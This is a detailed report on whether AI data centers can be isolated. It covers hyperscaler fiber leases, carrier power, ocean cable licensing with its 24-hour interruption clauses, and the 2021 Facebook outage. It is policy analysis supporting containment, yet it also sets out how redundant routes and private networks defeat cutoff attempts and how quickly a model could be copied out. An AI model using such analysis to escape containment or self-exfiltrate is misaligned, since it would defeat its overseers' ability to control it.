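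Planned sites in Norway and Britain were also going to join the AI WAN, according to Converge Digest. Microsoft pulled out of the British site in October 2026, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center*. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also taken over capacity in Norway and Texas that was first linked to OpenAI, though that capacity may not join the AI WAN until long after the change of tenant.

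### What 120,000 miles of fiber means

Microsoft's two published descriptions of the fiber in this network differ slightly. *Infinite scale* announced "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US", while the company's feature on the Atlanta site describes 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some newly built and some "acquired by Microsoft years ago and repurposed". The two are compatible if "new" means new to the AI network.

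Microsoft doesn't say how much of the fiber was newly built, but it says its total mileage grew by more than 25 percent in a year. An undated Converge Digest article puts the whole network at 275,000 miles. If that was the total before the expansion, a 25 percent increase would mean about 69,000 of the miles were new and the other 51,000 were older fiber. This is a rough guess, because the 275,000 figure may come from a different year or be counted differently.

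Microsoft's 120,000 miles, like Google's totals, is almost certainly the combined length of individual fiber strands. Even Lumen has only about 340,000 miles of cable routes, and Microsoft is very unlikely to have added a third as many in a year. Over a distance of 700 miles, 120,000 miles of fiber is 171 strands, about a fifth of the 864 that a single long-distance cable can hold. In principle, all of Microsoft's mileage could be in one cable that a single excavator could cut.

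The real network spans the continent and surely uses many cables. But we can't tell from the number of miles how many separate routes connect the two sites, or who owns the cables along them.

Carriers probably own at least some of the fiber in Microsoft's network. In older posts about the network, Microsoft wrote that it invests in dark fiber for routes within cities, over land and under the sea, and described getting such fiber through partnerships. Microsoft also uses custom connections from Lumen between its data centers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026).

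### How Amazon wires a region

According to its documentation, Amazon divides its cloud infrastructure into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are many kilometers apart, so a fire or flood is unlikely to damage two of them. But they are within 100 kilometers (60 miles) of each other, close enough for copies of the same data in different zones to stay up to date. Redundant fiber reserved for Amazon connects the zones.

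James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, said in a 2014 conference talk that traffic enters or leaves a region through transit centers, buildings where Amazon connects to its peers, its transit carriers, its customers' private lines and its own backbone. Each region has more than one transit center, and each zone has redundant paths to them, so the region stays connected if one fails.

Amazon's backbone links its regions worldwide, except those in China. Amazon says it encrypts all data traveling between its facilities before the data leaves the building. A carrier that owns the cable could measure the light in a strand but couldn't read the data or tell an AI model from photographs.

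A region that lost a transit carrier would still have the backbone and its other links to outside networks. Arnold and colleagues found in 2020 that Amazon relied on its transit carriers more than Google did. But even losing all of them would not have cut Amazon's sites off from each other.

To isolate one building in a region, an outsider would have to disable its fiber links to the rest of its zone, to the other zones and to the transit centers. Shutting down all the transit centers would cut off the entire region, affecting every bank and hospital that uses it, but the zones could still exchange data with each other.

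### Does most internet traffic pass through northern Virginia?

Amazon opened its first cloud region in northern Virginia. Many articles repeat the claim that 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passes through the area, which would give a few local companies enormous power over the internet if it were true.

The figure comes from the economic development office of Loudoun County, which has used it for years to promote the county to data center companies. It may derive from an older claim about MAE-East, one of the first internet exchanges, which was in northern Virginia. A common estimate in the 1990s was that about half of all internet traffic crossed MAE-East. That was plausible when there were few exchanges and even two networks in the same foreign country might connect through the United States.

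The claim can't be true today. A large share of traffic is video, and much of it comes from caches inside access networks or from servers in the viewer's country. A film that someone in Lyon streams from a French server doesn't cross the Atlantic. The very large exchange in São Paulo mostly connects networks whose traffic doesn't need to go through Virginia.

Northern Virginia has an exceptional concentration of data centers, and many services elsewhere depend on computers there. When Amazon's region there failed in October 2025, it disrupted apps and websites in many countries, but the cause was a fault inside Amazon's systems. A carrier in Virginia can't stop traffic that never enters the state, and it would struggle to isolate Amazon's buildings there for the same reasons as anywhere else.

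### Why carriers began selling fiber

The research company TeleGeography reports in *The State of the Network* (2026) that transit prices for 100-gigabit connections fell 12 percent a year from 2022 to 2025 in the cities it surveyed. At that rate, a carrier has to sell about 14 percent more capacity every year to keep its revenue steady. In the most competitive markets, the lowest offers were 5 cents per megabit per second a month, or $5,000 a month for the whole connection.

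Many carriers could manage this because international internet traffic grew by about 24 percent a year over a similar period. But the biggest users were moving to their own networks. Backbone carriers used most international bandwidth as recently as 2016, but by 2024 content and cloud companies used almost three quarters of it.

Lumen's accounts show that cheap transit was only part of the pressure. According to Lumen's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American investors, revenue from internet services rose by $74 million in 2025. The heavy losses were in older business products, with revenue falling by $344 million for traditional private data networks and $116 million for Ethernet services. Revenue from dark fiber and conduit, the underground ducts that hold cables, rose by $112 million, about a quarter of those two losses combined.

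Selling fiber suited Lumen because it already had spare strands and empty ducts, and AI companies were willing to pay part of the price in advance. These payments helped raise its cash from operations by $405 million in 2025, even as total revenue fell by $706 million.

Lumen's sales to hyperscalers also help those customers do without Lumen. In its annual report, Lumen lists hyperscalers among its competitors and warns that new technology lets customers bypass its network. A hyperscaler that leases dark fiber can increase its capacity by installing better equipment at the ends, without buying anything more from Lumen.

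### The Lumen and Zayo contracts

Lumen sells custom networks to large customers under the name Private Connectivity Fabric (PCF). TeleGeography names Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as buyers of Lumen's fiber within and between cities. *Lumen CEO* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Lumen had signed PCF agreements worth more than $13.5 billion, including $700 million in the third quarter.

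The hyperscalers' share of that is unclear. In an April filing, Lumen (2026) attributed nearly $13 billion of deals to "hyperscalers, neo clouds, social platforms, and AI companies". (Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out computers for AI.) IEEE ComSoc gives a figure of about $8.5 billion for Amazon, Meta and others, which may be an older total or leave out some customers. None of these figures gives the value of any single hyperscaler's contract or the miles of fiber it covers.

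Signed PCF contracts still carry delivery obligations and performance conditions, and Lumen warns that bad weather or trouble with supplies, workers or permits could delay construction. For comparison, *Note 5 — Leases* in the same annual report puts Lumen's operating lease revenue at $1.1 billion in 2025, which covers offices and equipment as well as dark fiber and conduit.

Zayo, another large American fiber company, has been privately owned since 2020 and publishes much less about its finances. In January 2025 it announced plans to build more than 5,000 miles of new long-distance routes over about five years. TeleGeography notes that Zayo, like Lumen, has cited demand from AI to justify new construction. The value of Zayo's contracts with individual hyperscalers is mostly unknown.

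These disclosures show that the hyperscalers depend on carriers for some of their fiber, but they are of limited use for identifying which carriers could interrupt a hyperscaler's backbone. A billion dollars could buy many strands on one route or a few strands on each of several routes.

### What a fiber lease leaves with the carrier

A carrier that leases out dark fiber usually still owns the cable and controls the duct it runs through. It sends repair crews when an excavator cuts the cable, and it keeps the records of where each strand runs and where it joins another.

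The carrier that leases out the fiber often owns the amplifier huts too. Light weakens as it travels through glass, so a long-distance route needs amplifiers to strengthen it, typically every 50 to 60 miles. A 700-mile route would have around a dozen huts. The hyperscaler installs its own amplifiers in the huts, but they commonly run on power that the carrier supplies.

The carrier gives up control of the equipment that lights the fiber, and with it the choice of what the strands carry and where the traffic goes next. It also loses sight of the traffic. A transit carrier can see the addresses on a customer's packets and block some of them, but the owner of a leased strand can only leave it alone or interrupt everything on it. The usual arrangements compare as follows:

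| What the hyperscaler uses | Who runs the equipment | How a carrier could stop the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | The carrier, beyond the connection point | Withdraw routes or shut the port remotely |
| Leased capacity | The carrier | Switch off the circuit remotely |
| Dark fiber, by lease or IRU | The hyperscaler | Disconnect the strands or cut power to the amplifiers |
| Its own cable in a leased duct | The hyperscaler | Physically interfere with the cable |
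| Its own cable in its own duct | The hyperscaler | No supplier controls the route |

Lumen also designs networks for its dark fiber customers and sometimes manages them, which would give it back some remote control. Hyperscalers have their own engineers and probably have little use for this, but the published descriptions of their contracts don't rule it out.

A carrier may also be able to pressure a hyperscaler by delaying repairs. After an accident, the carrier's crew has to rejoin hundreds of broken strands one group at a time, and a carrier in a dispute could leave the hyperscaler's strands until last. Contracts commonly set repair times to prevent this, and the hyperscaler would notice quickly, but it would have more trouble proving intent than if the carrier had disconnected it.

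### Could a carrier take the fiber back?

A carrier that wanted its fiber back would have little legal basis for taking it. IRU contracts usually let the carrier end them only if the customer commits a serious breach, such as not paying, and fails to correct it after a warning. A hyperscaler that has paid most of the price in advance is unlikely to fall behind on the rest. The carrier could still physically disconnect the strands, but it would face an expensive lawsuit and probably an urgent court order to reconnect them.

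A cutoff would also harm Lumen's own business. Lumen owed $17.8 billion at the end of 2025, though it has since paid some of that down, and it is relying on AI companies for growth. In the fall of 2026 it made a deal with Microsoft that gives Microsoft's salespeople credit toward their targets when customers adopt Lumen's services, Narcisi reported.

Suppose a data center has six fiber paths to its sister sites, all with the same capacity and all half full. The hyperscaler owns one, carrier A supplies three and carrier B supplies two. If carrier A disconnected its three paths, the other three would be full but could carry all the traffic. If carrier B also disconnected its two, the site would still be connected, but the hyperscaler's own path could carry only a third of the traffic. The company would have to pause large transfers, but it could still operate an AI system or copy one out of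 the building.

The names on the contracts may be misleading, however. Lumen leases "a substantial portion" of its fiber network from other companies, according to its annual report. If A leases one of its three paths from B, B can cut half of the data center's paths by itself. If the hyperscaler's own cable runs through a duct that belongs to A, the two carriers can together cut all six. Two paths from different companies may also share a trench. A careful hyperscaler will check for these overlaps before it signs, but an outsider who only counts suppliers could easily overestimate or underestimate the carriers' power to cut off the data center.

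Carriers sometimes lease out fiber that they themselves lease, which also creates slower risks. A customer might have a 20-year right to strands that its carrier holds on a shorter contract, which a cable owner farther up the chain could refuse to renew. According to *Note 5 — Leases*, the operating leases on which Lumen is the tenant had an average of 7.4 years left at the end of 2025, though many are for offices and equipment. A carrier's bankruptcy might also put some rights in doubt, since American law lets a bankrupt company reject certain contracts and a judge might have to decide whether an IRU is one of them. In either case, a hyperscaler would probably have months or years to find replacements, and whoever bought a bankrupt carrier's network would want to keep its best customers.

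A court or government order would change the carrier's position much more than a commercial dispute would. A lawful order would give the carrier a strong defense against a claim for breach of contract. An order could also cover every supplier at once, and the simultaneous loss of suppliers was decisive in the McColo case. Whether any law allows such an order is a separate question.

The carriers' records might be as useful to a government as their crews. A carrier knows where its own part of a path begins and ends, but it may not know that the path leads to a particular AI data center, because the hyperscaler can join the carrier's strand to another company's fiber partway. A government that collected the records of all the carriers near a site could work out most of the leased paths. To find the paths the hyperscaler built for itself, it would need the hyperscaler's help or people on the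 ground looking for cables.

Carriers would need time to carry out a disconnection order, because crews would have to reach the right places and identify the right strands among hundreds that serve other customers. One mistake could take a hospital offline. Meanwhile, the hyperscaler would see its links failing and could move its traffic. Such an order looks best suited to a case where officials have prepared for weeks and the company is unwilling to help but isn't trying to evade them.

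At Microsoft's Atlanta site, the electricity supplier could act faster than the fiber carriers. Microsoft says the local grid is reliable enough that it doesn't need on-site generators or uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, so the GPUs would presumably stop almost as soon as the grid power did.

### OpenAI and Anthropic build networks of their own

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems have mostly used other companies' networks, but that is starting to change. According to Mauldin's *Connecting the AI Revolution* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks to connect their most important data centers, though both still depend on the hyperscalers for computing power and worldwide reach. Mauldin, who studies long-distance networks at TeleGeography, thinks the two companies increasingly resemble network operators. He doesn't give the size of either network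 or name the suppliers.

These networks could make it harder to isolate an AI system even when a hyperscaler cooperates. If Microsoft disconnected a building from its backbone at a government's request, a tenant with separate fiber into the building might still have an outside connection. Officials would need to know about that fiber and get the tenant or its carriers to disconnect it.

A new network probably has fewer routes than one Google or Microsoft has been extending for two decades, and it may get all its fiber from a few carriers. For the next few years, those carriers may be able to disrupt OpenAI or Anthropic more than they can disrupt a hyperscaler, at least on the links the AI companies run themselves.

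## Ocean cables and the governments that license them

A carrier can disconnect fiber that it leases to a hyperscaler, but not a cable that the hyperscaler owns. Governments do have power over ocean cables, because every cable needs permission to come ashore. That power matters more as hyperscalers take over the capacity. Content providers, a category that includes all four hyperscalers, accounted for 75 percent of the international network capacity in use in 2025, Mauldin reports. In 2016 their share was less than half. On the main Atlantic, Pacific and intra-Asian routes, it was at least 80 percent by the end of 2024, according to TeleGeography.

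### What the 75 percent includes

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use most of the capacity in the content provider category. In *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, Mauldin (2026) also counts Apple, Oracle, Alibaba, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and content delivery companies such as Akamai and Cloudflare. To qualify, a company must run its own long-distance network, separate from the carriers' public internet backbones. The category also includes AI companies and neoclouds, and Mauldin says nobody can separate out AI's share of the demand.

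The figure counts only capacity that crosses a border, so it leaves out Microsoft's links between Atlanta and Wisconsin and films streamed from a server in the viewer's own country. It also measures capacity in service, including what companies hold in reserve, rather than the data carried. For both reasons, it doesn't mean that these companies carry 75 percent of the world's traffic.

Internet bandwidth is a separate measure that covers the public internet's international links but not private backbones. It totaled 2,259 terabits per second (Tbps) in mid-2026, up from 1,835 Tbps a year earlier (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). Content providers were using about 6,300 Tbps of international capacity in 2025. If that was 75 percent of the total, the total was 8,400 Tbps, and the public internet's links made up only a little over a fifth of it. In that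 case, shutting down all the public links would leave most of the capacity between countries in service.

The shift to private networks may be nearly complete. Mauldin expects content providers' international capacity to grow ninefold between 2025 and 2035, only slightly faster than total international capacity, which he expects to grow by 24 percent a year, or about 8.6 times over the decade. The content providers' share would therefore rise only to about 79 percent. Carriers still used most of the capacity on a few smaller routes at the end of 2024, including those from Europe to East Asia and to sub-Saharan Africa.

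### Owning a cable, a fiber pair or a service

An ocean cable contains several pairs of fiber strands, with one strand in each pair for each direction. Repeaters on the seabed strengthen the light along the way, using electricity sent from shore through a conductor inside the cable. At each end, submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) turns electrical signals into light and back again. The operator of a pair's SLTE decides what that pair carries, but the operator of the power supply can affect every pair in the cable.

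A hyperscaler that owns a whole cable controls all of its equipment. In a consortium, several companies split the cost of a cable and decide together how to run the parts they share. A company can also own one fiber pair in a cable and light it with its own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE). An indefeasible right of use (IRU) gives a company long-term use of a fiber pair or of some capacity on the seller's equipment. Companies can also lease capacity for a shorter time.

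| What the hyperscaler has | Who lights the fiber | Which other company could stop the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A whole cable | The hyperscaler | None, without physical interference |
| A share in a consortium | The consortium, or each member on its own pairs | Whoever runs the shared equipment |
| One fiber pair | The hyperscaler | Whoever runs the power supply |
| An IRU on a fiber pair | The hyperscaler | The cable's owner |
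| An IRU or lease for capacity | The seller | The seller, remotely |

Mauldin's public list of cables that content providers own grew from 20 in 2017 to more than 60 in August 2026. The list understates content providers' control, because they have also bought fiber pairs, indefeasible rights of use (IRUs) and leases on other companies' cables.

Google has the most cables of the four hyperscalers and owns several by itself, including Equiano, which runs down the west coast of Africa. It started with a share in Unity, a Pacific cable that opened in 2010. Its current projects include Pacific Connect, a group of Pacific cables that will cost well over $1 billion and was due to start opening in 2026. Meta joined a consortium to build 2Africa, a cable around Africa, but it plans to own its next big project, Waterworth, a group of cables that will circle the globe and land in the United States,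 Brazil, South Africa and India.

Amazon has fewer cables. In November 2025 it announced Fastnet, its own cable from Maryland to County Cork in Ireland, which it expects to open in 2028. Microsoft has mostly invested in cables with partners. It shares Marea, which runs from Virginia to Spain, with Meta and a Spanish-owned carrier, and has a share in Amitié, which connects Massachusetts, Britain and France and opened in 2023.

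Fastnet and Waterworth should depend less on other companies than Marea does. They still need permission from a government at each end.

### The cable that never reached Hong Kong

In October 2016, Google and Facebook announced the Pacific Light Cable Network (PLCN), as Converge Digest reported. It was to run about 12,800 kilometers, mainly between Los Angeles and Hong Kong, with branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. Google and Facebook each owned one of the six fiber pairs in the main trunk. The other four belonged to Pacific Light Data Communication (PLDC), a Hong Kong company that later became a subsidiary of Dr. Peng Group, the fourth-largest telecom provider in mainland China.

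The three companies applied for a license in 2017 and hoped to open the cable in 2018. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses cables that land in the United States, let them build and test the American end while it considered the application. By 2020 they had laid most of the cable, according to Data Center Dynamics, but still had no license to use it.

On April 2, 2020, Google asked for temporary permission to use the part of the cable between the United States and Taiwan. It said it needed the capacity immediately and would otherwise have to buy it elsewhere at "significantly higher prices", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Clears on Google’s Application to the Federal Communications Commission*. Within six days, Google had signed a provisional security agreement with three government departments, and the FCC had granted permission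 for six months.

Team Telecom is a committee in which the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense review foreign involvement in American telecommunications. On June 17, it recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong landing and PLDC's part of the application. It supported the landings in Taiwan and the Philippines if Google and Facebook signed final security agreements, according to NTIA's *Executive Branch Recommendation for a Partial Denial and Partial Grant* (2020).

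The committee was worried about spying. Announcing the recommendation, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) cites Dr. Peng Group's relationship with Chinese intelligence services and its obligations under Chinese law. It adds that such a fast, high-capacity cable would encourage American traffic bound for other parts of Asia to pass through Hong Kong, where China could collect it.

The companies withdrew their application on August 27, 2020. Google and Facebook filed a new one the same day, without Hong Kong or PLDC. They signed their security agreements in December 2021, after Facebook's parent company had become Meta, and got the license on January 26, 2022.

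Under that license, Google uses one fiber pair to Taiwan and Meta uses one to the Philippines (FCC, 2022). The companies have disconnected the part that led to Hong Kong, and PLDC's four pairs remain unused. Each pair can carry at least 24 terabits per second, so at least 96 terabits per second of the trunk's capacity is idle. PLDC still has two-thirds of the votes on the trunk's shared equipment, although Google and Meta assured the FCC that PLDC can't use those votes to interfere with their pairs.

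Google and Facebook had strong reasons to accept the government's conditions, since they had already spent the money and could not use the cable without a license. A government probably has more leverage over a hyperscaler at that point than after the cable opens and customers depend on it.

### Twenty-four hours' notice

The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google requires the company to be able to stop all or part of the traffic between the United States and the cable within 24 hours of notice. Google would do this by disabling or disconnecting circuits at the landing station or elsewhere in the United States. The department's agreement with Meta has the same requirement for the pair to the Philippines.

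The requirement was not a special response to China. The 2018 conditions for Havfrue, a cable between New Jersey and Denmark, include a similar requirement without the 24-hour limit, according to FCC.report (2018).

The clause requires Google to be able to interrupt the traffic, but it doesn't specify who may give the notice, on what grounds, or whether Google must obey. Other parts of the agreement fill some of this gap. Google has to answer the agencies at any hour and work in good faith to resolve their security concerns to their satisfaction. If it breaks the agreement, the agencies can ask the FCC or a court to have Google's part of the cable disabled. Google also accepted that money wouldn't make up for a violation, which should help the government get a court order quickly.

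Google's own staff would still be the ones to disconnect the cable. If they refused, officials could try to enter Equinix's landing station in El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Google decides who may enter the locked cages that hold the equipment, but Equinix may go in during an emergency. One cage contains the shared power supply. Turning off that supply might not stop the cable, because the far end of a long cable can often power the whole line alone. Unplugging the fiber would be a more reliable way to stop traffic.

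A day's notice is very slow for containing an AI system, though it may be fast enough for a dispute over spying. Google's pair can carry 24 terabits (3 terabytes) per second, so a one-terabyte model could cross the Pacific in less than half a second. In 24 hours, the pair could carry about 259,000 copies of the model.

The agencies might find the information Google must give them more useful. It includes a detailed map of the cable and its land connections, a list of the places where the cable meets other networks, and the names of the people in charge. Anyone who can manage the American equipment remotely must work in the United States and pass a background check. Officials who wanted to cut this cable would know where it goes and whom to call, whereas a land carrier may know only its own stretch of a hyperscaler's route.

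### Why revoking a license is slow

The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 lets the president refuse a license, or revoke one after notice and a hearing, to protect the country's security or its interests abroad. An executive order delegated this power to the FCC, which needs the State Department's approval to grant or revoke a license.

The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) made the first major changes to the rules since 2001. The FCC now presumes it should reject any new cable to a "foreign adversary" country, such as China, Russia or Cuba. An applicant can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. To explain the rule, the FCC cited earlier security objections to PLCN and to a proposed extension of another cable to Cuba.

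The 2025 rules also bar cable owners from making new IRU or lease agreements that would let a company under a foreign adversary's control install or manage SLTE on a cable that lands in the United States. The rules define a cable system as extending to the SLTE, even if this equipment is in a data center well inland. A license can therefore cover equipment inside a hyperscaler's building.

Until 2026, however, a company could run this equipment without a license if it didn't own part of the cable or control its landing station. The FCC didn't know how many such companies there were and planned to ask the cable owners. On June 25, 2026, the FCC (2026) adopted an order that gives most of these companies an automatic license with conditions. The draft of that order, FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), describes the lack of rules as a national security gap. The FCC (2026)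 postponed many of the final rules indefinitely when it published them in July.

The same order is meant to speed up approvals. Licensing a cable used to take around nine months but has recently taken more than three years in some cases, according to TIA's *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, an article from a telecom industry group. Applicants that meet ten security standards can now usually skip the Team Telecom review. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, a law firm's summary, lists no standard that explicitly requires the ability to interrupt traffic, though the one on physical and logical security controls might cover it. If it doesn't, the government could approve new cables without the promise that Google and Meta made for PLCN.

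Neither order makes revocation suitable for an emergency. The FCC normally has to tell a company what it did wrong and let it correct the problem. The two sides then exchange written arguments, and the State Department has to approve the decision. The FCC can deny the company a chance to correct the problem if the violation was willful or if public safety makes it necessary, but the 1921 act still requires notice and a hearing.

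Under PLCN's license, a breach of the security agreements is grounds for ending the license without further action by the FCC. But in 2025 the FCC said it would follow due process and get the State Department's approval for these terminations too. The FCC's description of the procedures doesn't include an emergency suspension, and even a hurried written hearing would probably take weeks.

Revoking a license makes the cable illegal to operate, but someone still has to disconnect it. In an emergency, officials would do better to use the interruption clause in a security agreement or emergency powers under other laws.

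### What a landing country can do that a carrier can't

When a carrier ends its service, a competitor can replace it, as Telia briefly did for McColo, but the government of a landing country can refuse to let a replacement cable land. It can act against every cable on its coast at once, whoever owns them, and enforce its decision with police. It can also decide who may run the equipment, as the United States did when it shut PLDC out of PLCN's operations.

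The country at the other end has the same power. Two Philippine government bodies are responsible for landing Meta's pair at Baler, on the island of Luzon, and one of them provided the space for Meta's equipment there. The government might therefore be able to disconnect the cable without help from Meta or any other private company.

Governments can also obstruct cables at sea by withholding permits. Companies planned to open the SJC-2 cable in East Asia in late 2020, but it entered service only in July 2025, after long delays in getting Chinese permits for the South China Sea. The builders of another cable, Apricot, plan to avoid those waters by routing it east of the Philippines. Competing Yemeni governments have delayed part of the 2Africa cable in the Red Sea, according to TeleGeography.

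Landing countries have much less power to single out one data center. A fiber pair mixes traffic from many of the owner's sites. Omdia analyst Brian Washburn points out in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era* that outside carriers can't see what Google sends over its private Pacific fiber. A government is unlikely to see much more without Google's help. It could ask Google to block only one site's traffic, but if Google refused, the government would have to stop the whole pair.

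### Why closing one cable seldom isolates a region

If the United States closed PLCN, Taiwan and the Philippines would both stay connected. In their application, Google and Meta named three other cables on the route to Taiwan and two on the route to the Philippines. They wanted to show that PLCN wouldn't be a bottleneck, but the other cables do exist, and Google partly owns one of them. Google would lose at least 24 terabits per second of capacity and might have to slow some large transfers while it moved the rest of its traffic.

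Hong Kong also stayed online without PLCN because it already had many other cables. Companies have since built more routes that bypass Hong Kong. According to TeleGeography, American opposition to direct links with China encouraged them to develop cables between the United States and Southeast Asia, including Echo and Bifrost.

The security agreements add to this effect. They require Google and Meta to look for more places to connect in Asia, such as Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam, so that less traffic depends on Hong Kong. Each new connection gives the companies another way around a closed cable, so a government that requires more connections for security also makes the network harder for itself to cut off later.

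In February 2024, accidental damage off Yemen disabled the AAE-1, EIG and SEACOM/TGN-Eurasia cables, and repair ships couldn't reach them for five months because of Houthi attacks on shipping. Opderbeck's *Untwisting the Security of Undersea Internet Cables* reports that a cut to four Red Sea cables disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia and Europe. The paper dates this to March 2025 but seems to mean the 2024 damage, since some counts treat SEACOM and TGN-Eurasia as two cables, which would make four.

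On September 6, 2025, a dragging anchor damaged four major cable systems in the same sea. Networks had to reroute a lot of traffic, and the Middle East lost a lot of data. Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers that they might see longer delays and rerouted their traffic. These accidents caused harm, but they slowed the connection between Asia and Europe without ending it. They are weaker evidence about what a deliberate cutoff would do, because a government could also close the remaining cables on its coast.

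Some places depend on a single cable. A volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, and the country waited about five weeks for a repair. Satellites provided a little capacity in the meantime. A hyperscaler would be unlikely to put a large AI data center somewhere with so few connections.

Most large AI data centers are on continents, where they can reach other countries by land fiber as well as ocean cable. If the French government closed every cable landing in France, French data centers could still use land fiber to reach Germany, Spain and other neighbors, and through them, cables on other coasts. The United States could close every landing station on its coasts, but to isolate its data centers from other countries, it would also have to cut the fiber that crosses into Canada and Mexico. Even then, an AI system running in several American data centers could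 keep serving American users and exchanging data between its sites over land.

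## The Facebook outage of 2021: a company that cut itself off

A government can close an ocean cable, but it would struggle to single out a company's data centers without that company's help. On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected all of its own data centers within minutes, without damaging a cable. Reconnecting them took more than five hours. Facebook's parent company changed its name to Meta later that month, and its engineers have since published a lot about the network and how they prepare for failures.

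### Meta's two backbones

Meta runs two long-distance networks, much as Google did with B2 and B4. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), the Classic Backbone connects data centers to edge sites, and the Express Backbone connects data centers to each other. Until about 2015, one network did both jobs. Facebook's *Building Express Backbone* explains that traffic between servers often came in large bursts, which could interfere with users' traffic.

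The Express Backbone consists of eight parallel networks, called planes, that each reach every Meta region (a group of data center buildings that share power and network connections). Each plane has a central controller that chooses paths and sends them to the plane's routers. This design keeps most faults and software updates within one plane, according to *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026). When links fill up, the network drops packets from bulk transfers, such as data for offline AI training, before it drops more urgent traffic.

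Because of AI, demand on the network has grown faster than Meta can add capacity, so the planes have less spare capacity to take over each other's traffic. Meta used to split traffic equally among them, which wastes capacity if one plane can carry less than the rest. In an example from Iqbal and colleagues, seven planes can carry 5 units each and the eighth can carry only 3. With equal shares, the network can carry 8 × 3 = 24 units without congestion. Turning off the eighth plane raises the limit to 7 × 5 = 35. Since January 2024, Meta has matched each plane's share to its capacity.

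Meta also now moves high-priority traffic from broken links to a backup path within about 5 seconds, whereas some partial failures used to cause losses for up to 90 seconds. The network handles more than 1,000 of these failures a day, so an outsider who cut a few links would add little to that number.

The links for AI training are growing faster still. In October 2025, Meta reported that the connection between one pair of sites in its new AI Backbone was twice the size of the global backbone it had spent ten years building. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), which describes one of its largest AI clusters, gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions, or 7 to 21 times the bandwidth of all the public internet's international links in mid-2026. The first AI Backbone routes are also short enough to need no amplifiers, so a carrier that owned the fiber couldn't stop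 the traffic by cutting power to an amplifier hut.

### One command and a faulty check

Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair fiber or update a router. On October 4, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess available capacity worldwide. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the command took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it, but a bug prevented that. Facebook didn't disclose the command or the bug, and it declined to say more when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool.

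The Express Backbone had eight planes by 2019, according to slides by Vasilyev (2019), a Facebook engineer. Separate planes help when a fault starts in one of them, but offer little protection against a command that applies to the whole backbone.

Losing the backbone set off a second failure. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into internet addresses. Facebook ran its own DNS name servers at its edge sites and announced their addresses to other networks by BGP. If a name server couldn't reach the data centers, it withdrew its routes. When one edge site has a problem, this sends users' queries to another site. But on October 4 every edge site lost its connection to the data centers at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes and nobody outside could reach them, even though they were still working.

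The missing name servers were the most visible symptom, but users would have had trouble even with working DNS. In *Facebook Outage Analysis*, Medina (2021) compared the routes to Facebook in Cogent's routing table before and during the outage. There were 309 at noon UTC and still 259 at 16:00, and all but one of the missing routes led to name servers. One surviving route covered two of the four name servers, but packets that followed it stopped at Facebook's edge. Connections to Facebook had begun to fail just before DNS did, which fits Facebook's statement that the backbone went down first.

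Other companies' measurements give a fairly consistent timeline. *Facebook's historic outage, explained* (Madory, 2021) uses traffic data from the monitoring company Kentik. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) uses data from Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS service.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 15:39 | Facebook's traffic drops and its routes begin to disappear | Madory; Medina |
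| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's DNS service can no longer find facebook.com | Martinho and Strickx |
| 21:00 | A route to Facebook's name servers returns | Madory |
| 21:20 | Cloudflare's DNS service can find facebook.com again | Martinho and Strickx |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook | Medina |

Estimates of the outage's length range from almost six hours to just over seven, mainly because some end when the domain name worked again and others when most users could get in. Medina's first update put the full return of DNS at about 21:30, but one from the next day put the start of its return at around 22:20. The earlier time fits the other measurements better.

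### Engineers locked out of their own network

Facebook's engineers couldn't simply reverse the command because they normally reached the data centers over the network that had failed, and many of their internal tools depended on DNS. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for emergencies, was down too. Employees lost their email, and some couldn't get into their offices because their badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

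Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had made the routers difficult to modify even for someone standing next to them. The engineers needed extra time to activate the procedures for getting in and accessing the equipment. Police officers would presumably find it much harder to reconfigure those routers without the company's help, though they could still unplug cables.

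After the backbone came back, Facebook's engineers increased the load gradually. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the caches that hold frequently used data. The engineers had practiced this in "storm" drills, in which the company takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

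The outage also caused trouble for other companies. Apps and people kept trying to reach Facebook, and Martinho and Strickx report that DNS services around the world had to handle 30 times as many queries as usual. Abruptly isolating a popular AI service might cause a similar surge.

### What the data centers lost

The data centers lost contact with users, the public internet and each other, so all three kinds of isolation occurred at once. Both backbones must have failed, although Facebook's account doesn't name either. The edge sites lost contact with the data centers, which they reached over the Classic Backbone, and ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) concludes that the data centers were also isolated from one another.

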